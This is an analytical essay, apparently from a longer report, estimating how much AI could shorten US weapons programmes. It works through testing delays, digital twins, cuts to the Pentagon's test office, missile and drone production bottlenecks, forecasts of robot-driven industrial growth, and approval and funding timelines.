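Some limits on testing are physical. The oxygen system of the T-7A, a training jet that Boeing is developing for the US Air Force, has to go through ten ground tests and 100 hours of flight, according to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*. Computers can't shorten those 100 hours, although several aircraft can share them. But the Air Force has been flying far more slowly than this limit allows. Government testing of the T-7A began in December 2023, and by the end of September 2024 the Air Force had flown 46.9 hours, by DOT&E's count. At that pace, 100 hours would take 21 months.

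A shortage of working aircraft is one reason for such a slow pace. GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) reports that between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew only 42 per cent of the 794 test flights it had planned for its two T-7A prototypes. Weather, maintenance and operational problems stopped the rest, and Boeing kept one prototype flying by borrowing parts from the other. Missile tests usually destroy the missile, so they need a steady supply. GAO reports that the Army expects to use up 240 missiles developing a replacement for the Stinger, a small anti-aircraft missile.

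Ships have the opposite problem, since a navy may have only one ship of a new class and want to use it. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), initial operational testing of the aircraft carrier Ford began in August 2022 and may not finish until fiscal year 2027 because of the ship's deployments.

Shortages of range capacity and staff can also delay testing. The Navy has only one remotely controlled ship, a retired destroyer, for close-range tests of ships' missile defenses. In 2026, a lack of spare parts and problems with maintenance staff were still keeping T-7A aircraft on the ground. More money could relieve most of these shortages.

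### Running tests and fixing faults

The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting, started quickly. In Steckler's account, the military stated an urgent need in 2011, Northrop Grumman won a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. But the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six more years of development and assessments. A series of accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the Fire Scout.

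The missile defence system THAAD took twice as long. Its contract dates from 1992 and testing began in 1995, but the Army did not field a system until 2008. Tests failed for years, and the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control.

Getting from the contract to the first flight or test took about one year out of seven for the Fire Scout and three out of sixteen for THAAD. Steckler does not divide the remaining years between running tests and fixing faults, and some of THAAD's must have gone to production. Lockheed's explanation suggests that fixing faults took more of THAAD's time than running tests did. With a faster test range, the Army would have learned sooner that the missile did not work, but Lockheed would still have had to build a better one. The Fire Scout's history is too sparse to suggest whether running tests or fixing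 faults took longer.

The T-7A's escape system has a more detailed record. To test it, engineers fix a cockpit to a sled on rails, put an instrumented dummy in each seat and drive the sled down the track. They blow a hole in the canopy and fire the seats out. The ejection takes seconds, but more than 15 months passed between a test in late 2021 and the next in February 2023. GAO attributed the gap to getting the results, analysing them with Boeing, persuading Boeing to change the design, and testing again. Part of the delay came from a disagreement over how to apply the standards for injury risk.

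AI could have shortened the analysis, but probably not the disagreement. Boeing has reported losses of more than $1 billion on the T-7A, according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023), so it was presumably reluctant to make costly changes.

The February test confirmed that a smaller explosive charge in the canopy puts less pressure on the pilots. But large pieces of canopy stuck to the dummies as they ejected, which could injure a pilot or make the seat spin. Officials thought the system needed at least seven more tests and planned one every three months, which would take 21 months. At the previous pace of one every 15 months, seven tests would take almost nine years. The system was still not fully qualified when the Air Force approved production in April 2026, 38 months after the February test.

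### Ten cycles of three months

The example programme's testing stage can be treated in the same way. The reliability example earlier used long rounds of 18 months. Suppose instead that testing consists of ten cycles of three months each. In each cycle, the team spends two months on the range, preparing and firing missiles, and one month analysing the results and making repairs:

testing time = number of cycles × (range time + analysis and repair time)

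Ten test cycles of three months each take 30 months. If AI cuts analysis and repair from one month per cycle to a tenth of a month, or three days, each cycle takes 2.1 months and the stage takes 21. If simulation also finds enough faults in advance to cut the ten cycles to four, the stage takes 8.4 months.

| Analysis and repair in each cycle | Ten cycles | Four cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 months | 12 months |
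| A tenth of a month | 21 months | 8.4 months |

Faster analysis on its own saves nine months, while fewer cycles on their own save 18. Avoiding a cycle also saves its range time, which faster analysis does not affect. Even with instant analysis and repair, ten cycles would take 20 months.

Three days is also optimistic for repairs, because someone has to make and fit the new parts. If half the month is physical repair that AI does not speed up, ten cycles take 25.5 months rather than 21.

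More range capacity could help about as much as faster analysis. If a second range cut the two months to one, ten cycles would take 20 months without any AI. If testing also needed only four cycles and each repair took three days, it would take 4.4 months.

Managers could remove some of the delay without AI or new test ranges. Officials at the Air Force's test centre told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers learned of faults later than necessary.

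Software also goes through cycles of testing and revision. In 2023 Boeing expected to finish the T-7A's flight control software that summer, but Air Force experts expected another five or six versions, at about six months each, because they thought flight tests would expose more faults. AI might write each version in days, but pilots would still have to fly with it to find its faults.

### What simulation can replace

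Cutting ten physical test cycles to four requires simulation to replace the other six. If each cycle exposes one serious fault, engineers would have to find six of the ten faults on a computer before the first launch.

They might do this with a digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system, updated with data from that system. After each launch, engineers would update the missile's twin with the measured temperatures, forces and flight path. They could then use it to predict the next launch, focus testing on the conditions where its predictions were least certain, and skip tests whose results they could already predict.

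Simulation is already useful for exploring variations. Army testers have built digital models of their vehicle ranges and told GAO that they can run far more trials on the models than on the real ranges, including trials in weather that the real ranges don't have that day. The team developing a new Army air defence radar runs simulations using data from two radars in Guam before going to the range.

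But full digital twins are rare. In July 2026 GAO found that only four of 48 programmes were developing or planning one, and all four were still working out how to carry out their plans. Another four had models, or planned them, without the live data that GAO considers essential to a twin. At least 30 programmes had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions, but only five planned to connect the prototype to a digital twin or a digital thread. A digital thread is a linked record of design, production and test data.

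The rules only weakly encourage programmes to use these tools. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies encouraged repeated short cycles of testing mainly for software and urgent purchases. The policies largely left out both these cycles and digital twins for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

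Access to the models is another obstacle. Air Force testers rely on procurement officials to obtain a company's models and data through the contract, and negotiating this has sometimes taken an extra year. The T-7A's acquisition strategy did not provide for timely access to Boeing's test data or digital model. Programme officials also told GAO that digital twins need expensive equipment and specialised staff, and that checking a model's accuracy takes a long time. AI could make the models cheaper to build, but it would not give the government a right to the data.

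GAO bases its case for digital twins mainly on leading companies' products, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to weapons. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, note that virtual testing is common in the car industry, but weapons have to work with many other systems and against enemies who adapt. Schmidt and Guertin, who were the two most recent directors of the Pentagon's operational test office when they wrote the article, say that few projects have shown that models can carry out true operational testing in changing battle conditions.

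The T-7A is the best-known case of a digital design that still needed years of testing. The Air Force calls it the service's first aircraft designed and built entirely by digital methods, according to AFLCMC's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*. Boeing says in *T-7A Red Hawk, straight and level* (2021) that the jet went from a design on a laptop to its first flight in 36 months. The prototypes first flew in late 2016, more than ten years before the Air Force's 2027 target for initial operational capability, reported in Air Force Times' *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (2026). Almost two of those years passed before Boeing had a development contract, so testing does not explain the whole gap.

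Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that the promise of digital design had been "over-hyped". He thought digital design was much more efficient than moving piles of documents around, but said it does not show how an unprecedented design will behave.

One of the jet's problems supports this view. At high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air steeply, the T-7A's wings moved in ways the engineers had not expected. An engineer on the programme told GAO that an aircraft's behaviour in those conditions is difficult to predict, either in a wind tunnel or on a computer. Boeing says it found the problem early because of its digital methods and because it already had two realistic jets flying. In 2021 it said it had solved the problem, but at the end of fiscal year 2024 the fix still needed more testing, according to TWZ's *New Details About T-7A Red Hawk Jet Trainer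 Ejection System Woes Emerge*. Digital tools may have helped Boeing find a solution quickly, but confirming it in flight took years.

The escape system shows another limit of simulation. Officials told GAO that there were few methods and little test data for judging how blast pressure in a closed cockpit injures the brain. A perfect simulation of the explosion could give the pressure at the pilot's head, but engineers would still need to know how much pressure causes a concussion.

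The T-7A programme uses a digital model but has no plans for a digital twin, so none of this shows that a twin would have failed. GAO thinks a twin could have provided better information for the production decision. AI might also speed up some of the work that contributed to the latest delays, such as the extra engineering analysis and the slow software work, but it would help less with the missing spare parts.

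Physical tests and simulations also depend on each other. Engineers learn how far to trust a model by comparing its predictions with measurements, and a model that matches measurements at one speed or temperature may still be wrong at another. The Navy uses live firings from its remotely controlled ship to check its simulations of missile defence. The ship is ageing, and GAO found no clear plan to replace what it does. Losing the ship would also make the Navy's simulations less trustworthy.

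Measurements from an early prototype may not be enough either. DOT&E will not use data from Boeing's two T-7A prototypes in its final evaluation, because the prototypes differ substantially from the later test aircraft. Models are least reliable for new kinds of weapon, which have the fewest relevant measurements, yet these are the weapons whose tests engineers would most like to avoid. The Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile programme, for example, feeds simulations from a detailed model into a digital thread, but plans only a handful of flights to check them against.

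A reasonable estimate for the example programme therefore depends on how new the missile is. The table assumes that design is instant, that AI cuts analysis and repair to a tenth of a month, and that all other stages stay the same. The numbers of cycles are guesses:

| Kind of missile | Cycles | Testing (months) | Whole programme (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a proven missile, with good models | 4 | 8.4 | 86.4 | 1.67 |
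| New missile using familiar technology | 8 | 16.8 | 94.8 | 1.52 |
| Unfamiliar AI design with more faults than usual | 12 | 25.2 | 103.2 | 1.40 |

Eliminating testing would shorten the programme to 78 months, a speed-up of 1.85. Faster testing could therefore save a lot of time, but even in the best case the programme would take six and a half years.

### Cutting the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work, and to reduce its staff. According to Steckler, the order cut the office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Another order in November directed the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements as part of a wider effort to field weapons faster.

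The case for the cuts is that DOT&E mostly reviews tests that other people run. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test agencies, so a smaller central office could mean fewer reviews and less duplicated paperwork without any loss of ranges or test pilots. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes. Delay can also lead to deaths in a war, and Ukraine now approves some unmanned systems in as little as two weeks.

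But the law still requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major programmes, and approval could take longer with fewer people to read them. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, and the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

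The potential time savings look small. DOT&E's earlier study of delayed programmes found that faulty weapons contributed to far more of the delays than problems with running tests did. The office had an interest in showing that testing was not to blame, but the histories of THAAD and the T-7A's escape system fit its findings. In the example programme, if dropping a review saved two months but let through a fault that later required another three-month cycle, the missile would arrive a month later than if the review had been kept.

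The main argument against the cuts is that soldiers may discover the faults instead. Staff at the test office told GAO that weapons were now more likely to be fielded with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services might use the Pentagon's rapid route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Schmidt and Guertin add that less testing could slow adoption, since commanders hesitate to rely on weapons whose limits they don't know. They support more automation and think AI could coordinate tests across many laboratories, but they object to removing experienced testers before reliable tools exist to replace them. As former directors of the office, they may be inclined to defend it, but they also know its work unusually well.

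How much harm limited testing does depends on the weapon. The Switchblade drones in the Replicator programme arrived fairly quickly by Pentagon standards, but according to Steckler, limited early testing had left the design unprepared for Russian jamming in Ukraine. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That approach is sensible for cheap drones with plenty of alternatives, but would be a poor one for an expensive missile defence system that may have only one chance to stop an attack.

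Skipping tests can also make fielding time a misleading measure. Suppose the army drops six of the missile's ten test cycles without better simulation to replace them. Ordinary units get the missile 18 months sooner, but it may still have six serious faults. Engineers then have to fix those faults after soldiers find them, and repair every missile already delivered instead of a few prototypes.

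## Judging how far production can be sped up

In the example programme, production set-up and first deliveries take 30 months, and ordinary units can use their first missiles after 144 months. A first batch would not last long in a war, so suppose the army needs another 200 missiles and the factory makes four a month. This adds 50 months, so the army waits 194 months, a little over 16 years, for a useful number. Instant design would cut that to 158 months, an overall speed-up of 1.23, compared with 1.33 for fielding the first missiles.

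Lead time is how long a missile takes from order to delivery, and the production rate is how many missiles the factory finishes each month. With a shorter lead time, the first missile arrives sooner, while a higher production rate shortens the 50 months that follow but has little effect on when the first one arrives.

CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates how soon the United States can replace the missiles it fired in its 2026 war with Iran. For the 2027 order of JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, it projects that the Pentagon will sign a contract six months into the fiscal year, the first missile will arrive 36 months later, and the rest will take another 11 months. Faster design would not shorten this 53-month total, because JASSM is an existing missile that the Air Force has been buying since the 2000s.

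### Why one interceptor takes two years

The PAC-3 MSE is an interceptor for the Patriot air defence system that destroys ballistic missiles by flying into them. Each one costs about $4 million. Defense Express' *How Long Does It Take to Produce One Interceptor Missile for Patriot* puts the lead time at about 24 months. Around 400 companies supply materials and parts to Lockheed Martin, which assembles the missile in Arkansas. Boeing makes the seeker, the radar in the nose that finds the target, at a single plant in Alabama.

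The rocket motor is another bottleneck. Solid propellant is scarce, and it takes a long time to harden after workers pour it into the casing. A company can harden more motors at once by buying more equipment, but each motor still takes just as long.

Lockheed makes about 650 of these interceptors a year. With a 24-month lead time, about 1,300 are in progress at any moment. If the company tripled its output without shortening the lead time, it would have about 4,000 in progress, and a customer placing a new order would still wait two years for the first one.

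In January 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to more than triple capacity, from about 600 to 2,000 a year. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's budget papers already list 2,000 as the rate that existing tools could reach with extra shifts. But Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin CEO Jim Taiclet outlines how new U.S. Department of War* reports that Taiclet expects to reach that rate only at the end of 2030, with new tooling, more workers, more automation and second or third sources for some parts. This suggests that suppliers and staff limit output at least as much as the assembly line does.

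New suppliers take time to qualify, which means proving that their parts work as well as the originals. A Polish company needed seven years to start making the tiny motors that steer the PAC-3 MSE, according to Defense Express. Boeing (2026) describes a seven-year agreement under which its production of seekers will triple, possibly well before the agreement ends. The Defense Express article probably misreads this agreement when it says that Boeing needs seven years to triple its output.

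New buildings seem to take less time than the whole expansion. L3Harris, which makes the interceptor's main motor, started building two plants in Arkansas in June 2026 and expects both to be operating by 2027 (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). In November, Northrop Grumman won a contract to make more motors and related parts for the same missile (Singsit, 2026, *Northrop Grumman secures $1.6bn PAC-3 MSE propulsion order*). The companies also have to hire workers, and Lockheed's expansion involves a 50 per cent increase in jobs at its Arkansas plant.

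Demand has grown much faster than any of this. The Army and Navy asked for 341 of the interceptors in the 2026 budget and 3,203 in the 2027 budget. The first of the 3,203 should arrive in May 2029. At the present rate, making all 3,203 would take almost five years, even if America's allies, who now receive half the output, got none. At 2,000 a year, it would take 19 months.

Although the PAC-3 MSE is an unusually demanding missile, its lead time is not exceptional. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for the most sophisticated American missiles. AI could help with tasks such as planning production, spotting defects and drafting a new supplier's procedures, but the supplier would still have to make and fire trial motors. Because a missile needs all its parts, speeding up 399 suppliers would not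 help much if the remaining one stayed slow.

### Small drones and Chinese parts

Small attack drones are much simpler, and Russia and Ukraine each build millions a year. The Pentagon wants 340,000 by the end of 2027 under a $1.1 billion programme called Drone Dominance. In March 2026, eleven companies won the first orders, for 22,320 drones in all. They were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

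*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after more than five months the winners had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 per cent of the order, and only three companies had finished. Ukraine uses that many drones in a day and a half. At the winners' pace, the Pentagon would need more than ten years to get its 340,000 drones, although a first order is a poor guide to how fast companies will deliver later ones.

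Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts that comply with American law. The Pentagon may not buy drones with certain Chinese components, and Western companies don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors and speed controllers to replace them. Officials knew this and intended the orders to encourage companies to make more. Neros, the first to finish, had already specialised in mass production, and it received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones. So some of the delay may come from having to create a new industry, and later orders could go faster.

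Drones also cost much more to build in the United States, partly because of wages. A Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker about $500 a month, around a tenth of American pay for similar jobs. Steckler cites a manufacturer who called building in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive" because of American limits on Chinese components. Even approved American drones often contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. The Pentagon has started paying for alternatives. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* reports the Pentagon's conditional support for one company's expansion. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand* reports that the Army has opened its depots to making drone parts.

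### Competition from data centres

AI is making some weapons harder to produce, because data centres need many of the same inputs. In the clearest case in Steckler's study, builders of uncrewed ships want Caterpillar engines, but the same engines power the backup generators that data-centre companies buy in bulk. Some electronic components for the ships' motors have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American.

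The competition extends to building factories. Kommersant's *FT узнала о нехватке ресурсов у оборонного сектора США из-за дата-центров* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, says data-centre developers are outcompeting American aerospace and defence companies for contractors, steel and factory equipment. Chipmakers have also moved capacity to advanced chips and away from the older ones that weapons use. Eric Fanning, head of the aerospace and defence industry's trade association, said defence companies buy too little to have much influence over suppliers.

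Ukrainian drone makers have a similar problem with optical fibre, which they use to build drones that the enemy cannot jam. One company reported a tenfold price rise, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. Suppliers will probably expand in response, but for the next few years, a forecast that adds the benefits of AI to today's production capacity will be too optimistic if it ignores how much of that capacity AI companies are taking.

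### Ten times the output from human workers

Aschenbrenner's answer to the production bottleneck was that robot factories would multiply. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate how fast, and they begin with a stage that needs no new robots. AI would direct human workers, watching through cameras and giving each one advice, while also reorganising whole factories. They estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

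| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | The best firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to factories |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the analysis a rough research note and say they are uncertain about each factor.

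The factor of three for better-run firms matters most and looks weakest. A top firm may owe its lead to better machines, a better product or better workers, and AI advice would not give every other firm the first two. The first factor already includes good workers, so multiplying the two factors probably counts some of the gain twice. If better organisation raised output by only half, the total would be six. The third factor assumes that twice as many workers would have enough machines and materials to produce twice as much.

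The factor of ten, even if right, applies only to the production rate. In the example programme, a factory making 40 missiles a month instead of four would finish the extra 200 in five months instead of 50. If design were also instant, the army would have them after 113 months, a speed-up of 1.72. The higher production rate wouldn't bring the first missile any sooner unless AI direction also shortened the 30 months of set-up. It might, since better planning helps construction crews as well as assembly workers, but the tenfold estimate doesn't measure that effect.

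### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories, which build more in turn. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year. They reach this estimate in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to control it.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers have about two dollars of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year. If all that output were new factories and equipment, manufacturers could double their capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that very capable AI would run the factories two to four times more productively, which shortens the doubling time to a year or less.

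The second method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night could do three times as much, and good direction might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI planning lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. Their appendix also concludes with a more cautious estimate than the main text, an initial doubling time of "a few years".

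*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) makes a later estimate from more detailed data. It uses input-output tables, which show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and tables showing how much equipment each industry owns. Binder assumes that robots and computer chips replace every worker, adds the cost of making the robots and chips, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

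If robot factories worth $100 million make $80 million of new robots and factories a year while $10 million of the old ones wear out, their total value grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months. Today's economy can't grow this way because there would be nobody to work in the new factories, so people consume about four-fifths of output. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

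The result does not depend much on the price of robots. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the technical version, making robots and computing ten times more expensive still gives a doubling time of just over two years. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows production methods to change and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate depends on full automation, meaning machines that can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. Binder argues that AI able to do all remote work could also control such machines, but no current machines could replace a whole workforce.

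Binder also expects a slow start. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so total production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity output would double in about four years, then again in another two.

A yearly doubling of output would save the example programme less time than an immediate tenfold increase. If the factory made four missiles a month in its first year, eight in its second and 16 in its third, the extra 200 would take 27.5 months instead of 50. At 40 a month from the start, they would take five months.

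### How fast robot production can grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from existing factories and parts. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because it started from such a small base. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years.

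They then look at what happened when wars suddenly raised demand for other goods:

| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth in output after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times |
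| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |

This record suggests that missile production could grow faster than planned. Going from 600 PAC-3 interceptors a year to 2,000 in five years requires growth of about 27% a year. At the wartime growth rate for fighter aircraft, Lockheed would reach 2,000 in about 14 months. A modern interceptor is much harder to make than a 1940s fighter, and the wartime government could take over car factories. But artillery shell production also grew faster than the interceptor plan requires, without a full mobilisation.

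Robot makers would first have to wait for factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant takes six to ten months. Labour looks like a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would require around 20 very large plants, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and up to 120,000 to run them.

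The tightest limit is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million of one type a year, and each humanoid in the study needs six, so robot makers could build only 500,000 humanoids a year even if they bought every one. Suppliers can expand production because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

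### Different dates and real disagreements

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the forecasts describe different periods. Denain and Rivière cover the first three years after demand jumps. They assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter a lot later. The yearly doubling that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder predict begins only after machines can do the work. For the transition, Binder forecasts tens of millions of robots within a few years, which is higher than the Epoch AI estimate but not wildly so.

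They do disagree about how much money and intelligence can shorten a long supply chain. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader argues that advanced chips could be the bottleneck because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. The reply is that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by expanding chip production more. That works in a model where every industry can grow in proportion to its investment. The experience of the interceptor's suppliers suggests that it can fail in practice, at least for a few years, because a well-funded new company still needs time to learn how to make a difficult part.

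Another disagreement is about the last few jobs that machines can't do. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This is reasonable for work that people can learn in weeks, but less convincing for making rocket motors, where even an established Polish firm took years to begin production.

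For weapons, timing matters more than the eventual growth rate. A government that needs missiles within three years would have to rely on existing factories, new ones that people build, and whatever help AI can give. A government planning twenty years ahead cannot safely assume that production will still be slow. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production.

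### Designing for existing factories

Engineers can also avoid some bottlenecks by designing weapons around parts that other industries already make in bulk. *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (Stone, 2026) reports that American start-ups are using car chips and pipes made for fracking. AI could be especially useful here because it could redesign a missile around many combinations of available parts and estimate the loss in performance for each. This might shorten production by months even if the design stage took as long as before.

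New low-cost cruise missiles are an early test. Anduril, an American defence company, signed an agreement in May 2026 and expects to deliver its first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda missiles in 2027. The Tomahawk, an older and more capable cruise missile, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery, according to CSIS. The Air Force plans to order 1,000 cheap air-launched missiles in 2027 and more than 5,000 in 2028. These are still plans, and the drone orders show how a shortage of parts can upset them. Cheap designs also can't do every job. A missile made from car parts might stop a slow drone, but probably not a ballistic missile arriving at several kilometres a second.

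Lavelle's Modern War Institute article proposes building flexible plants before anyone knows what they will make. Such a plant could switch quickly from one product to another, so when AI produced a better missile design, workers would reprogram machines instead of ordering new ones. To keep the plants busy in the meantime, the Pentagon would place steady orders for cheap weapons with short lives, and pay for them partly with money it now spends maintaining old equipment.

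The orders would also keep suppliers in business and workers in practice. But the Pentagon would be buying weapons it expects to replace soon, and general-purpose machines usually make any one product more slowly than machines built for it. If a war had already started, switching the plant to a new missile would mean making fewer of the old one.

Suppose flexible plants and a design that suits them halve production set-up in the example programme, from 30 months to 15. With instant design and no change to the other stages, the results are:

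| Production | First unit (months) | Speed-up | 200 more missiles (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up takes 30 months, 4 missiles a month | 108 | 1.33 | 158 | 1.23 |
| Set-up takes 15 months, 4 a month | 93 | 1.55 | 143 | 1.36 |
| Set-up takes 15 months, 8 a month | 93 | 1.55 | 118 | 1.64 |
| Set-up takes 15 months, 40 a month | 93 | 1.55 | 98 | 1.98 |

Each speed-up is relative to the original time of 144 months for the first unit or 194 months for the larger force. Doubling the monthly output saves 25 months, which is more than the saving from halving the set-up time, but only for an army that needs the larger force.

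Halving set-up time also requires the parts to arrive in time. If the new missile used a specialised rocket motor that took 24 months to deliver, a flexible assembly plant would be ready nine months before the motors arrived. Set-up would then take 24 months rather than 15, and the first unit would have its missiles after 102 months, a speed-up of 1.41.

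## Judging how much approval and funding time is a matter of choice

The example programme spends its first 24 months on approval and funding. This stage doesn't require casting a rocket motor or building a factory, so in principle officials could finish it in a few weeks. Whether they would depends on politics and organisation, so the time approval takes is harder to forecast than the time propellant takes to harden.

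### The four approvals

An American weapons programme needs an agreed requirement, money from Congress, permission to pass each milestone, and a signed contract.

The requirement sets out what the weapon must do. Under the old process, JCIDS, a military service or other sponsor wrote the documents and the Joint Staff, which works for the most senior officers, reviewed and validated them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *Improving the Process for Developing Capability Requirements* (McGrath, Schlomer and Mansouri, 2023) reports that this review took an average of 336 days for 20 Navy programmes, while official guidance allowed 103. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* checked a sample of programmes in 2021 and found that none had met that target.

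Funding comes through the yearly budget cycle, and a new idea usually takes about two years to get money, according to rebuilding.tech's *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death*. It can take longer if Congress doesn't agree on a budget in time. The 2025 government shutdown, the longest in American history, delayed funding for various defence contracts. Hale and Lord (2024), reporting to the Senate for a commission on budget reform, said the process was not always adequate for a military that has to respond quickly.

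GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) surveyed 24 programmes, which had spent over two years on average completing the paperwork for their latest milestone decision. The paperwork covered up to 49 kinds of information and took 5,600 staff days, roughly the work of 11 people for two years. As many as 56 offices could review a single Air Force document, some of them more than once. These figures are more than a decade old, but equally detailed newer ones are hard to find.

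Contract award is the most variable step. GAO looked at 129 weapons contracts from 2014 to 2016 and found that they took from under a month to over four years to award, as HSToday reported. The median award time for all but the smallest defence contracts fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, according to Federal News Network. But GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) found that the median for contracts over $50 million rose by 70 days in the same period, and major weapons usually need contracts of that size.

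Adding these figures would overstate the delay, because the steps overlap. Staff can write milestone papers while engineers are designing and testing. CSIS's finding that central oversight barely slows major programmes could therefore be right even though the papers take two years.

### Writing papers and waiting for decisions

Each step combines paperwork that AI could speed up with a decision that people have to make:

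| Step | Work AI could speed up | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Drafting, finding gaps, suggesting replies to comments | Whether the services accept the replies |
| Budget | Cost estimates and supporting papers | Which programmes get money |
| Milestone | Plans, assessments and briefings | Whether the programme is ready |
| Contract | Requests for offers, comparison of bids | Which company wins, and on what terms |

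In the 2015 survey, programmes spent about half the time on writing and half on review. If the example programme followed the same pattern, writing would take 12 of the 24 months, rather than the four assumed earlier, and an AI that wrote everything instantly would cut the stage by half. But if staff write the papers during a two-year wait for money, that wait determines how long the stage takes, and instant writing would not shorten it.

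AI could shorten some of the reviews too. The Joint Staff returned one Army document in GAO's sample because a section was missing, which delayed the programme by about 30 days. Software could have caught that before anyone submitted the document. Settling comments usually took longest, though, and AI can draft a reply in seconds but can't make the other side agree. One Air Force programme lost more than six months while officials argued about its priority for funding, in a step that was supposed to take two weeks.

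Faster writing could also lead to longer documents. In a case from the 2015 study, reviewers asked for so many additions to one Navy plan that it grew from 100 pages to 243, even though the official in charge of engineering plans wanted only limited, specific information. If extra pages take no effort to write, reviewers may ask for even more, which would give the next office more to read.

The Army Contracting Command is merging separate contracts for identical software and developing what it calls a smart contracting tool, according to *Army Contracting Command Exec Director Highlights Efforts to Accelerate Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026). Merging the contracts should save time with or without AI, because officials will have fewer contracts to negotiate.

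### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has changed most of its approval system since early 2025. It has abolished JCIDS and replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related weapons. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Army also let these executives decide whether to release new equipment to units. A November 2025 strategy calls for replacing the formal comparison of alternatives at the start of a programme, and for fitting test plans to the programme's size and type.

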